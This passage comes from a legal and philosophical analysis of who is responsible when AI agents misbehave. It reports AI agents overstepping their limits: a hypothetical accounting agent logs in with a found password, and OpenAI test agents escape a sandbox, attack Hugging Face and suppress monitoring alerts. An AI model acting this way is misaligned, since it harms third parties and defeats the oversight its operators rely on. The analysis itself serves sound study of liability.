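The best reply to the argument is that people can be held accountable for their earlier decisions, even though nobody decided that the agent should take the password. People decided to build an agent that nobody can fully predict, to sell it, and to connect it to the internet with a deadline and a client's accounts. Similarly, few people would excuse the keeper of a pet tiger for not knowing whom it would bite.

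Two of the texts treat the choice to use AI this way. NIST calls it the "joint responsibility of all AI actors" to determine whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool for the purpose, and says the decision to deploy should rest on an assessment of risks, costs and benefits. IMDA tells organizations that some risk will always remain after precautions, and that they must decide whether they can accept it. A firm that has followed this advice has a record of somebody accepting the risk that its agent would do something nobody had foreseen, so after the break-in it can hardly claim that no human decision was involved.

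This reply works well against the claim that the regimes miss misaligned behavior altogether, but it is weaker as a way of finding fault. Saying that the firm must answer for deploying the agent may mean that deploying it was wrong, which will be true of some deployments but can't be true of all. If the agent saves thousands of hours and rarely oversteps, and the firm took sensible precautions, an honest assessment of the kind NIST recommends could well support using it. A court that called the decision careless merely because harm followed would be inventing a fault, as the argument implies courts will.

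Or it may mean that the firm must answer for the result even though deploying the agent was reasonable, because it chose to take the risk and expected to profit from it. Holding the firm accountable then doesn't require inventing a failing, so the argument no longer holds. This is accountability without fault, which fits the OECD's and IMDA's wording but not a rule that makes the supplier prove carelessness. It is also compatible with some philosophers' claim that nobody deserves blame in such a case, since liability does not require blame.

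The problem of many hands also arises here. The developer decided to release the model, the integrator decided to build a product on it, and the firm decided to use it. Each could say that someone else made the decision that mattered. NIST's "joint responsibility" covers all of them but does not specify each one's share. Responsibility is easiest to trace when one company made every choice, as OpenAI did in training and testing its research model.

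## The responsibility gap: the argument that no one is to blame

A complete record of the accounting agent's break-in would show the supplier who trained the model, who sold the agent and who set it to work. It might still be unfair to blame any of them. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn for themselves make such cases unavoidable, because the people behind them no longer know or control what the machines do.

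### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. A manufacturer hands control of a machine to its operator by explaining in the manual what the machine will do. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode. In some cases nobody is responsible, such as when a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, and the vehicle falls into a hole. People would call this an accident, and society would bear the loss.

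Learning machines, Matthias argues, produce far more cases of this last kind. The argument has four steps:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they knew the particular facts surrounding their action and could freely have chosen to act otherwise.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot know what it will do in a particular situation (the knowledge premise).
3. They do not control what it does there either (the control premise).
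4. So they do not deserve blame for it.

Society could avoid the problem by giving up such machines, but Matthias thinks it won't, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. Society must then live with a responsibility gap, in which blame for a harm seems warranted but nobody meets the conditions for it.

Matthias supports the two middle steps by describing how programmers have gradually lost control. A programmer who writes every line can find any error and is rightly to blame for it. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, the programmer no longer dictates the order of the steps but can still read and correct the rules. A neural network contains no such rules, so its maker has to test it to infer what it has learned. If it keeps learning in use, the test results go out of date. An agent also works out of its maker's sight, so the maker may hear of a fault too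 late to intervene.

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own settings since the sale. It can also say that a system that learns by trial and error must make some errors, so this error doesn't show that anyone built the elevator badly.

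The argument applies even if the accounting agent does not learn on the job, because its developer can only test it and cannot watch it work on a stranger's server. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, extends the argument to users, who write the request but cannot predict how the agent will carry it out. An agent could then commit a crime for which no one is responsible, since criminal law usually requires a guilty mind.

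### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Matthias asks only whether people are responsible for what a machine does, while Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, also asks whether the machine itself could be. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It does so deliberately, for reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be tried for the bombing.

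- **The programmers.** Blaming them is fair only if they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it accepts that risk. A weapon that learns can also make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home.
- **The commanding officer.** An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target, having accepted that risk. But a shell does not select what it hits. The more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible for its choices.
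- **The machine.** To blame something is to treat it as a fit object of punishment, and Sparrow argues that punishment requires something that can suffer. He doubts that a machine ever will. The law does not offer a defendant here either, since AI systems count as objects rather than legal persons wherever the law has ruled on the matter, according to Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*

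Sparrow's closest comparison is with child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not fully control them, but do not understand enough to be responsible for what they do.

Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, disagrees and argues that existing moral ideas about war are enough to determine who is to blame when such a weapon wrongfully kills someone. Sparrow's conclusion does not extend to an accounting firm, since few people think that ordinary business must stop unless someone is to blame for every accident. But his reasons for ruling out each candidate for blame still apply, to the extent that the agent really chooses its own course.

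### Danaher's retribution gap

Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), separates liability to compensate a victim from liability to be punished. This distinction makes the problem look smaller in one respect and larger in another.

Compensation is the smaller part of the problem. The law can make people pay for harm they are not to blame for, through strict liability, rules that make one party liable for another's acts, or an insurance fund. The supplier could recover its $80,000 in any of these ways even if Matthias is right that no one is to blame.

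Punishment is harder, because on the retributive view a punishment is just only if the person deserves it. Danaher points to psychological experiments in which people set punishments according to what the wrongdoer deserved, even when they said they favored deterrence. As robots cause more harm, people will look for someone to punish. The robots cannot deserve punishment, and Danaher argues that their makers usually won't either, because retribution requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, not just ordinary carelessness. Because large teams build these systems, each person bears only a small share of any blame that remains.

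A strict retributivist could reply that there is no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this. He is concerned that people want someone punished even when no one deserves it, which may lead them to find scapegoats or lose trust in courts that cannot name a culprit. Fining a company may not satisfy the public. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers punished as well as the banks. In a later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome.

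### Which step the critics reject

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He disagrees both with pessimists, who would scale back or halt AI systems, and with optimists, who hope to bridge the gap. One could defend his position by rejecting the first step of Matthias's argument and claiming that holding someone responsible can mean several things, only some of which require knowledge and control of the particular act. For instance, the accounting agent's developer might owe the supplier an explanation without deserving punishment.

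Kiener (2025) agrees that the control and knowledge conditions raise a serious difficulty but reaches the opposite conclusion to Matthias, arguing that AI creates an abundance of responsibility because many people are responsible for the harm. The accounting case does have many candidates, but if all of them are responsible, somebody still has to decide how much each one owes.

Other philosophers accept Matthias's reasoning but think it covers only one of four gaps, the gap in culpability, where nobody is rightly to blame. There may also be a gap in moral accountability, when the people involved cannot explain to one another what the system did, and a gap in public accountability, when officials cannot explain it to citizens. The fourth is a gap in active responsibility, when the people who build and use a system do not recognize their duty to prevent harm or cannot carry it out. The gaps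 have different remedies. Better records might help the accounting firm explain the break-in to its client, and training might help its staff prevent another, but neither would make anybody more blameworthy for the first break-in.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp hold that the real problem is a gap in control. They keep the argument's premise about control but change what people should worry about. If nobody adequately controls an agent that can break into other companies, the agent is dangerous before it has harmed anyone, and finding a person to blame afterwards does not make it safer.

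Another reply is that people can take responsibility without having been at fault. Danaher discusses a version modeled on military command, in which senior managers at a robotics company would answer for its robots as commanders answer for their troops. They would be responsible even for acts they didn't know about or control, as long as they knew this when they entered the business. Knowing it might also make them more careful about what they release.

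Danaher sees several problems with this. After the Second World War, the Allies executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Many people think that verdict was unjust. A rule this strict could also discourage useful inventions, and it would be hard to apply to a scattered group of programmers with no one in charge. A more basic limit is that agreeing in advance to answer for an agent does not make a manager guilty of the harm it does. The manager can still apologize, pay or resign, which gives the victim someone to turn to.

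### A developer who expects some misbehavior

Matthias's argument fits a developer that did not expect its agent to misbehave. Many developers now know that some of their agents will misbehave, though not which ones. Suppose the accounting agent's developer estimates from its tests that one job in 100,000 will end in a break-in, and its customers run ten million jobs. The developer should expect about a hundred break-ins, but it cannot predict where or when.

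Matthias considers this kind of knowledge in a footnote. Even if 97% of elevators work almost perfectly, he writes, that is no guarantee against errors and so "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". But blame does not require certainty about who the victim will be. We would still blame someone who throws bricks off a roof into a busy street without knowing whom they will hit. The developer likewise knows enough to be blamed for releasing the agent, if releasing it was wrong.

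Whether the developer did wrong depends partly on what it told its customers. In another footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling its elevators without properly advertising the dangers. If the developer did warn its customers, the accounting firm would be responsible under Sparrow's reasoning about programmers, because it used the agent anyway. The supplier, however, received no warning and had no say in that decision.

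So general foreknowledge seriously weakens the knowledge premise. It weakens the control premise much less, because the developer cannot prevent a particular break-in without knowing which job will lead to it. But the developer can control how often break-ins happen by restricting the agent's access, selling it to fewer customers or not releasing it. This control can be considerable, since ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could cut the rate of break-ins in OpenAI's tests more than a hundredfold.

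But a lower rate still leaves some break-ins. If the remaining risk was worth taking, the developer did nothing wrong by releasing the agent and could not have stopped the break-in that happened. So the gap remains, but only for the harm left over after reasonable precautions.

Danaher rejects the idea of closing even this gap by calling it reckless to build any autonomous machine that might do harm. He argues that people do not treat the makers of other useful devices this way when someone misuses them, and that it would be unfair to do so if the designers could not reasonably have expected the machine's behavior. The unfairness argument does not help a developer that expects a hundred break-ins. The comparison with other devices is also weaker than it looks, because nobody misused the accounting agent.

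The argument does little to excuse OpenAI's decision to let the test continue on June 27. The on-call staff could not have known that Hugging Face would be the target, but they could have stopped the test. The argument is stronger for July 8, when the agents escaped through a flaw that nobody had known about, although agents had reached the internet once before.

### How people assign cause and blame

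People assign blame whether or not philosophers can justify it. Carro and Lagnado ran five online experiments with 689 British and American participants to study how people do this. Each participant read a story in which a conversation between an AI system and a user named Henry Brown led to accounts being hacked at the fictional Zonda National Bank. Participants then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without that party.

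In the first experiment, with 50 participants, Brown asked the AI only to "generate money quickly" and the AI chose to hack the bank. Participants rated the AI 80.4 as a cause and Brown 42.2, an effect size of 0.78 (psychologists usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). The second experiment, with 159 participants, varied how much the AI decided. When Brown ordered the hacking, participants rated him the greater cause, at 82.0 to the AI's 62.2, even though the AI still carried it out, with an effect size of 0.52.

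In the third experiment, with 160 participants, the human and the AI swapped roles, so the AI asked for money and Brown chose to hack the bank. Participants rated Brown above 92 as a cause, well above the rating for the AI that had made the same choice in the second experiment (an effect size of 0.73). When one party explicitly ordered the hack and the other obeyed, participants saw the human as the greater cause, whether the human gave the order or obeyed it.

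The fourth experiment, the most relevant to liability, added the developer. It also had 160 participants, who each read one of two stories. In the misuse story, Brown ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the AI despite its own tests showing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks. In the misalignment story, Brown asked only for money and went grocery shopping. The developer had done too little security testing, and experts said it could have anticipated the failure with enough testing.

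| | Cause | Blame | Could foresee it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | | | |
| User | 85.7 | 87.5 | 71.3 |
| AI | 54.3 | 49.2 | 53.5 |
| Developer | 77.9 | 77.8 | 80.8 |
| **Misalignment** | | | |
| User | 38.1 | 36.4 | 25.1 |
| AI | 73.3 | 68.5 | 60.5 |
| Developer | 81.8 | 82.2 | 61.7 |

In the misalignment story, participants rated the developer as far more of a cause than the user (effect size 1.53). They also rated the developer as more of a cause than the AI, but that difference was small enough to be chance (0.29). They did, however, blame the developer more than the AI (0.46). Brown's score as a cause was lower than the 50.9 he received for the same request in the second experiment, which did not mention a developer.

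Carro and Lagnado conclude that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because people keep holding humans responsible even when an AI chooses the crime. This fairly describes the participants, but Matthias and Sparrow make a claim about who deserves blame, which a survey cannot refute. Danaher predicts that people will look for a human culprit, so the results fit his argument too. The gap is also supposed to appear when a developer has taken every reasonable precaution, and none of the experiments tested that case. The developer did something wrong in both stories.

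The results bear on how much knowledge people require before they blame someone. Participants thought the developer in the misuse story, who had seen the test results, was much better able to foresee the harm than the developer who had tested too little (effect size 0.70), yet they blamed the two about equally. The stories also differ in what Brown asked for, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the developer's knowledge. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants may have had general foreseeability in mind, meaning that the developer should have expected some harm, if not this particular hack.

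The fifth experiment gives a reason not to rely on such intuitions when deciding who should be held accountable. Its 160 participants read stories that described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When Brown asked only for money, his score as a cause was 25.0, about half what it had been when the story described a single AI. His request and his part in the crime were the same in both versions.

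Danaher describes earlier research that found similar quirks in how people blame robots. In one study, people blamed a delivery robot less when it explained what it was doing. In another, they held robots less responsible the less human the robots looked. He warns that a manufacturer could exploit this by designing a robot to attract blame that the manufacturer deserves.

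## Intent: laws that require a knowing wrongdoer

A traveler who picks up the wrong suitcase at an airport by mistake has not stolen it, because theft requires the intent to take someone else's property. Fraud requires a deliberate lie, or at least indifference to the truth, and computer intrusion generally requires the intent to get in without permission. Lawyers call the state of mind that a crime requires *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". The requirement protects people from punishment for accidents and reserves the harshest penalties for those who chose to do wrong. Some civil claims, such as fraud, have a similar requirement.

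If a human bookkeeper at the accounting firm had found the engineer's password and logged in under her name, a prosecutor could easily show that the bookkeeper knew the account belonged to someone else. The agent took the same steps, but it can't be prosecuted because it is not a legal person. The law does apply to the accountant, but she asked only for a report, and neither she nor anyone else at the firm or the developer knew the password existed.

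In criminal law, a smuggler who tricks a courier into carrying drugs is guilty, and the courier, an "innocent agent", is not. Krook applies this principle to people whom an AI agent hires through gig-work platforms to do tasks that together amount to a crime. Each worker's guilt would depend on what that worker knew. But the principle assumes that a guilty person directed the innocent one, and here there may be no such person, only an AI model. Krook therefore proposes new rules, including strict liability for users and hired workers when the risk is common knowledge, and strict liability offenses for developers when the harm is public or systemic.

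A developer's general knowledge that some break-ins will happen may be enough for blame, but it does not easily satisfy a law that requires knowledge of a particular intrusion. A developer that expects a hundred break-ins in ten million jobs is practically certain that some will happen, and American criminal law often treats practical certainty about a result as knowledge of it. But prosecutors rarely apply this rule to statistical predictions. For example, nobody charges a construction company with knowingly killing its workers, even though a company that builds enough skyscrapers can be practically certain that some will die.

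### The federal hacking law and the Hugging Face attack

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Four of its offenses could plausibly apply to the attack on Hugging Face. They differ in the state of mind they require and in whether the intruder must have caused damage.

| Offense | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the damage |
|---|---|---|
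| Obtaining information | Intentional, without authorization | No damage needed |
| Damage by sending code or commands | None, but the sender must knowingly send the code | Intentional |
| Reckless damage | Intentional, without authorization | Reckless |
| Damage and loss | Intentional, without authorization | None, but damage and loss must occur |

The agents' conduct closely fits the first offense because they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded private code without permission. If 700 OpenAI employees had done this and written down that they were authorized to attack only the test's target, the case against them would be strong.

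Showing that OpenAI intended the access is much harder. The company intended its agents to attack the test's target programs inside a sandbox. One agent noted that only the target server was authorized. That note would be damning evidence against a human hacker, but it helps OpenAI because it confirms that nobody had told the agent to attack Hugging Face.

A prosecutor could try to prove willful blindness, which courts sometimes accept in place of knowledge. The defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. OpenAI's staff let the test continue on June 27 despite finding the message board, but they investigated and shut the service down on July 5. Their conduct looks more like an inadequate response than an effort to avoid learning the facts.

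The Act also lets victims sue for money if their losses reach $5,000 within a year. Those losses can include the cost of an investigation and revenue lost while a service is down, so the supplier in the accounting case could claim much of its $80,000 loss. Negligence law rarely covers purely financial loss, so the Act would suit the supplier better, but the supplier would have to prove that a person or company it can sue intended the login.

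### What former prosecutors and the FBI director say

Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that former Justice Department lawyers differ on how far prosecutors could go. Michael Zweiback, who led the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, says the department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If an agent escaped and did substantial damage, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company.

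Kiran Raj, a former senior official who specializes in cybersecurity law, is more doubtful. He thinks it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of the companies was trying to break into others' systems. He expects that even if an agent acts intentionally, its intent will be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". Sid Mody, a former cybercrime prosecutor, says the case law could go "a bunch of different ways".

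The wording of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act supports Raj's view. One of its offenses covers damage caused recklessly, but only if the access was intentional. A company's reckless testing of agents does not amount to choosing to enter a stranger's computer. Zweiback's approach would work better under a statute that punishes recklessly creating a danger.

Jack Nelson, the security chief and deputy general counsel of the software company Ivanti, compares the developers to someone who keeps a tiger and does not lock the cage. The owner did not want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could, and so is responsible for leaving the cage unlocked. This is a sensible argument for making the owner pay, but the Act's access offenses require something close to intent, and the owner did not intend the attack.

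At a congressional hearing in September, FBI director Kash Patel said the bureau should pursue people who create models that go rogue "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". He said it could not punish people who lawfully created something that a criminal then altered. Neither description fits the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI did not build its models to commit crimes and no criminal took them over. Patel was describing how the bureau should use its resources, not interpreting the statute, but under his priorities it would not pursue most cases of misaligned behavior. Attorney General Todd Blanche said only that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law. The FBI had not announced any investigation when Tucker's article appeared on September 24.

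### Treating AI as a risky agent without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, think the law should stop requiring a guilty mind in such cases. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they argue that current AI programs do not have intentions the way people do. If liability depends on intention, a company could escape it by having a program do the work. They propose judging the program, and the people and companies that design and use it, by objective standards, which do not depend on what anyone was actually thinking.

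The law already uses such standards in many places. Courts usually interpret a contract by what its words would mean to a reasonable reader, whatever one party privately meant. In negligence cases, they compare a driver's conduct with that of a reasonable driver, and strict liability does not require even that comparison. Courts also sometimes presume that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their acts. Ayres and Balkin suggest that the law could ascribe intentions to an AI program in a similar way, or hold those responsible for it to a standard of conduct such as reasonable care.

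One of Ayres and Balkin's examples is defamation. In the United States, a public figure who sues over a false statement must prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A chatbot that invents a criminal record for a senator has no beliefs about the senator in the sense the rule requires. Ayres and Balkin would instead ask whether the people behind the chatbot took reasonable steps to reduce the risk of such inventions when they designed it.

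They also argue that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not lower anyone's duty of care. In the accounting case, this means the firm should be no better off for having used an AI agent instead of a bookkeeper. A court could infer from the agent's conduct that the login was intentional, and then treat the firm like an employer whose bookkeeper had done the same. Or it could ignore the agent's apparent state of mind and decide whether the firm took sensible precautions.

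Under the proposal, a court could count a sentence such as "We should continue" as evidence of intention, just as it would if a person had written it, without settling whether the Hugging Face agents really understood what they wrote. This makes it easier to ascribe an intention to an agent, but treating that intention as OpenAI's would still require a rule that makes one party liable for another's acts.

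Objective standards are easier to defend when the result is a payment than when it is a prison sentence. Sending an engineer to prison for an intention that a court has ascribed to a program would punish someone for a choice they never made. Danaher's retribution gap would remain. The proposal removes the need to find a guilty mind, but if the chosen standard is reasonable care, the supplier may still recover nothing when everyone was careful.

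### California's ban on the autonomy defense

California has taken a smaller step. The bill AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, added Section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (the autonomy defense). The ban applies to civil actions, as the law firm Baker Botts notes, so it would not affect a criminal prosecution.

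The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no example of this defense succeeding. In the best-known attempt, Air Canada refused to pay a bereavement discount that its chatbot had told a passenger he could claim after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02.

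Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts would read the bill too broadly and exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate amended it on September 2, 2025 to clarify which defenses and evidence remained, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis, *AB 316* (2025). The final text expressly preserves a defendant's right to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the supplier sued the accounting firm in California, the rules would work roughly like this:

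- **Barred:** The agent broke in on its own, so the firm is not liable.
- **Causation:** The supplier would have shut the server down anyway, because another intruder had used the same password.
- **Foreseeability:** No reasonable firm would have expected the agent to search public files for passwords.
- **Others' fault:** The supplier's engineer published the password, and the developer rewarded the model for finishing tasks by any means.

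The foreseeability argument is very close to the one the section bans. An agent's independence is often the reason nobody foresaw what it would do, so a careful defense lawyer can describe the same behavior as unforeseeable instead of autonomous. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes an earlier committee analysis that expected defendants to argue that an AI had acted unforeseeably. The earlier analysis called this "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose", but the enacted text does not foreclose it.

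The last argument on the list lets a defendant point to the fault of another "person or entity". An AI system has no legal personality, so a court would presumably not assign it a share of the damages.

The section also creates no new ground for liability. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim, as the Senate Judiciary Committee emphasized, and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, conceded that the bill would not make cases easier to prove. If a claim requires knowledge, the plaintiff must prove it. A company that replies "We did not know" is disputing that element rather than blaming the machine.

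### LASST's suit over computer crime

On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, asking the court to apply the section to the Hugging Face attack. The suit appears to be the first public case that seeks to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems, according to CNBC reporting cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

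LASST alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer-crime statute, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Because it covers causing access, the statute is somewhat broader than the federal one. OpenAI ran the agents and so helped to cause the access, even if no employee touched Hugging Face's servers, but it violated the statute only if it did so knowingly.

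Only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can sue under the computer-crime statute, and Hugging Face has not sued. LASST therefore relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over business practices that break other laws. A private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property, and LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. This is a plausible basis for suing, because in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the state's supreme court accepted diverted staff time as a loss, provided that the organization did not spend it on preparing the lawsuit.

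LASST can make at least two arguments that OpenAI acted "knowingly." The first is that OpenAI knew its agents were escaping and kept running them anyway. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes the suit in these terms, and the takeover of June 26 and the restart of July 7 support this argument. But OpenAI could have known that agents had reached the internet without knowing that they would break into a particular company. The second argument is that some agents wrote that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and that their knowledge counts as OpenAI's.

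LASST cites Section 1714.46 to argue that OpenAI, which developed and deployed the agents, is responsible for what they did. The section bars OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the agents acted on their own. But it doesn't specify whose knowledge counts, and its drafting history suggests that plaintiffs must still prove knowledge. On that reading, OpenAI could argue that no person at the company knowingly caused the access.

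OpenAI called the attack a serious incident but said the suit was "completely without merit". LASST wants no damages, only an injunction and its legal fees. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorization, whether directly or through its agents. This wording raises the same problem again, because if agents broke into another company against OpenAI's wishes, OpenAI could say that it had not knowingly disobeyed the court.

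### The attorney general's suit over public nuisance

The suit that California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI on November 16 depends less on who intended the break-in, because both claims concern OpenAI's own alleged conduct. Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of violating the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safeguards.

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the use of a road or a river. The state can ask a court to order those responsible to end it. The California Attorney General argues that OpenAI endangered everyone who relies on internet-connected computers by testing models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. California courts have accepted similar reasoning about products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court largely upheld an order against paint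 manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing of the hazard, without requiring that they know which children the paint would poison.

That precedent would help Bonta, since it is much easier to show that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous than that it knew they would attack Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, and had deliberately removed the usual filters. But using nuisance law to regulate an industry is contested. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a large opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that the state had stretched nuisance law too far. OpenAI could argue that applying nuisance law to software testing also stretches it too far.

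The deception claim concerns OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a statement that is likely to mislead the public can be deceptive even if the company did not mean to deceive anyone. Bonta nevertheless emphasizes what OpenAI knew, and said at a press conference that it "knowingly tested a dangerous product" (Farrell 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California*).

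According to Stanciuc, the state wants an injunction, an order to end the alleged nuisance, the surrender of profits from the risky practices, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends heavily on what a court counts as a violation. It would be about $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI, if the court counted only the 80 or so losses of control, but far more if it counted every customer OpenAI misled.

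According to Boone, OpenAI pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, and objected that the suit singles it out over a problem common to every major lab. That objection could help either side. If every lab has the problem, OpenAI may not have been unusually careless, but it would struggle to say that the problem surprised it.

Some of Bonta's evidence supports his request for an injunction against a continuing danger but does not show what OpenAI knew before the July attack. He cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. In his newsletter of November 22, Bonta accused OpenAI of having "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*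 (2026). By late November, no ruling had been reported in his case or in LASST's.

A third complaint, also from November, relies on much more general knowledge. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits, whose lawyers include LASST's founder, accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of developing systems they know they cannot reliably control. Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a court accepts such general knowledge, almost any developer that has been frank about its models' risks would meet the requirement, whereas requiring knowledge of the particular break-in would exclude nearly all misaligned behavior.

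## Negligence: what carelessness means when behavior cannot be predicted

The supplier's negligence claim would depend on whether the firm or the developer took reasonable care. The supplier would not have to prove that anyone wanted the break-in or knew about it. California judges tell jurors to decide how "a reasonably careful person" would have acted in the defendant's situation, which is hard to decide when nobody can predict what an agent will do on a particular job.

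### How much care is reasonable

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge had been careless. The barge broke loose in New York harbor while its attendant was ashore, hit a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. Someone on board could have noticed the leak and called for pumps. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

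B < P × L

Hand concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours. His test, which lawyers call the Hand formula, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Lawyers usually apply it to one precaution at a time.

Suppose again that one in 100,000 of the accounting agent's jobs ends in a break-in, and that customers run ten million jobs. If each break-in costs its victim $80,000, the developer should expect a hundred break-ins and $8 million in losses, or 80 cents a job. The developer considers three precautions, each added to the one before.

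| Precaution | Added cost per job | Further break-ins prevented | Loss prevented per job | Careless to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software watches every job and stops suspicious ones | 10 cents | 60 | 48 cents | Yes |
| A person checks the one job in 500 where the agent reaches a login page it has no permission to pass | 4 cents | 30 | 24 cents | Yes |
| A person watches every job from start to finish | $20 | 9 | 7 cents | No |

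Constant human supervision would cost $200 million and prevent $720,000 in losses. It would be worth the money only if a typical break-in cost more than about $22 million. A developer that takes the first two precautions has therefore been careful by Hand's standard, even though ten break-ins still happen. If the supplier is the victim of one of them, it has no negligence claim against the developer.

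Real cases rarely include such figures. The probability is the hardest to estimate because it can vary a hundredfold with a model's setup, as it did in OpenAI's tests. If the accounting agent's break-ins were a hundred times rarer, even the monitoring software would cost far more than it saved. Jurors seldom do this arithmetic, but lawyers on both sides make arguments of the same form.

OpenAI's decision to let its test continue on June 27 looks poor on this comparison. A pause would have delayed the company somewhat, while continuing risked letting the agents reach other people's computers. Even a small chance of that would probably have justified a pause, though the chance looks larger in hindsight than it did to the staff on duty.

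A plaintiff probably could not use OpenAI's improved monitoring since the attack to prove carelessness, because American courts generally bar plaintiffs from using improvements made after an accident that way. The rule exists so that defendants are not afraid to make repairs.

A defendant also cannot win simply by showing that its competitors were no more careful. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though most tug companies did not yet supply radios. OpenAI's point that every major lab has the same problem would be only a partial answer to a negligence claim.

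### Foreseeing the kind of harm

The probability in Hand's formula is the one a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand. If nobody could have foreseen a harm, nobody was careless for failing to prevent it. But courts usually require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. In a Scottish case that reached the House of Lords in 1963, workers had left a manhole open, surrounded by paraffin lamps. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned an eight-year-old boy. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the workers should have expected that a lamp might burn a child, and that was enough for liability.

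Much then depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. Nobody foresaw that the accounting agent would log in as a particular engineer to copy a supplier's figures. But it was much easier to foresee that an agent unable to finish its task might use access it had no right to. No fixed rule determines which description is correct, so the supplier's lawyers would argue for the broad one and the developer's for the narrow one.

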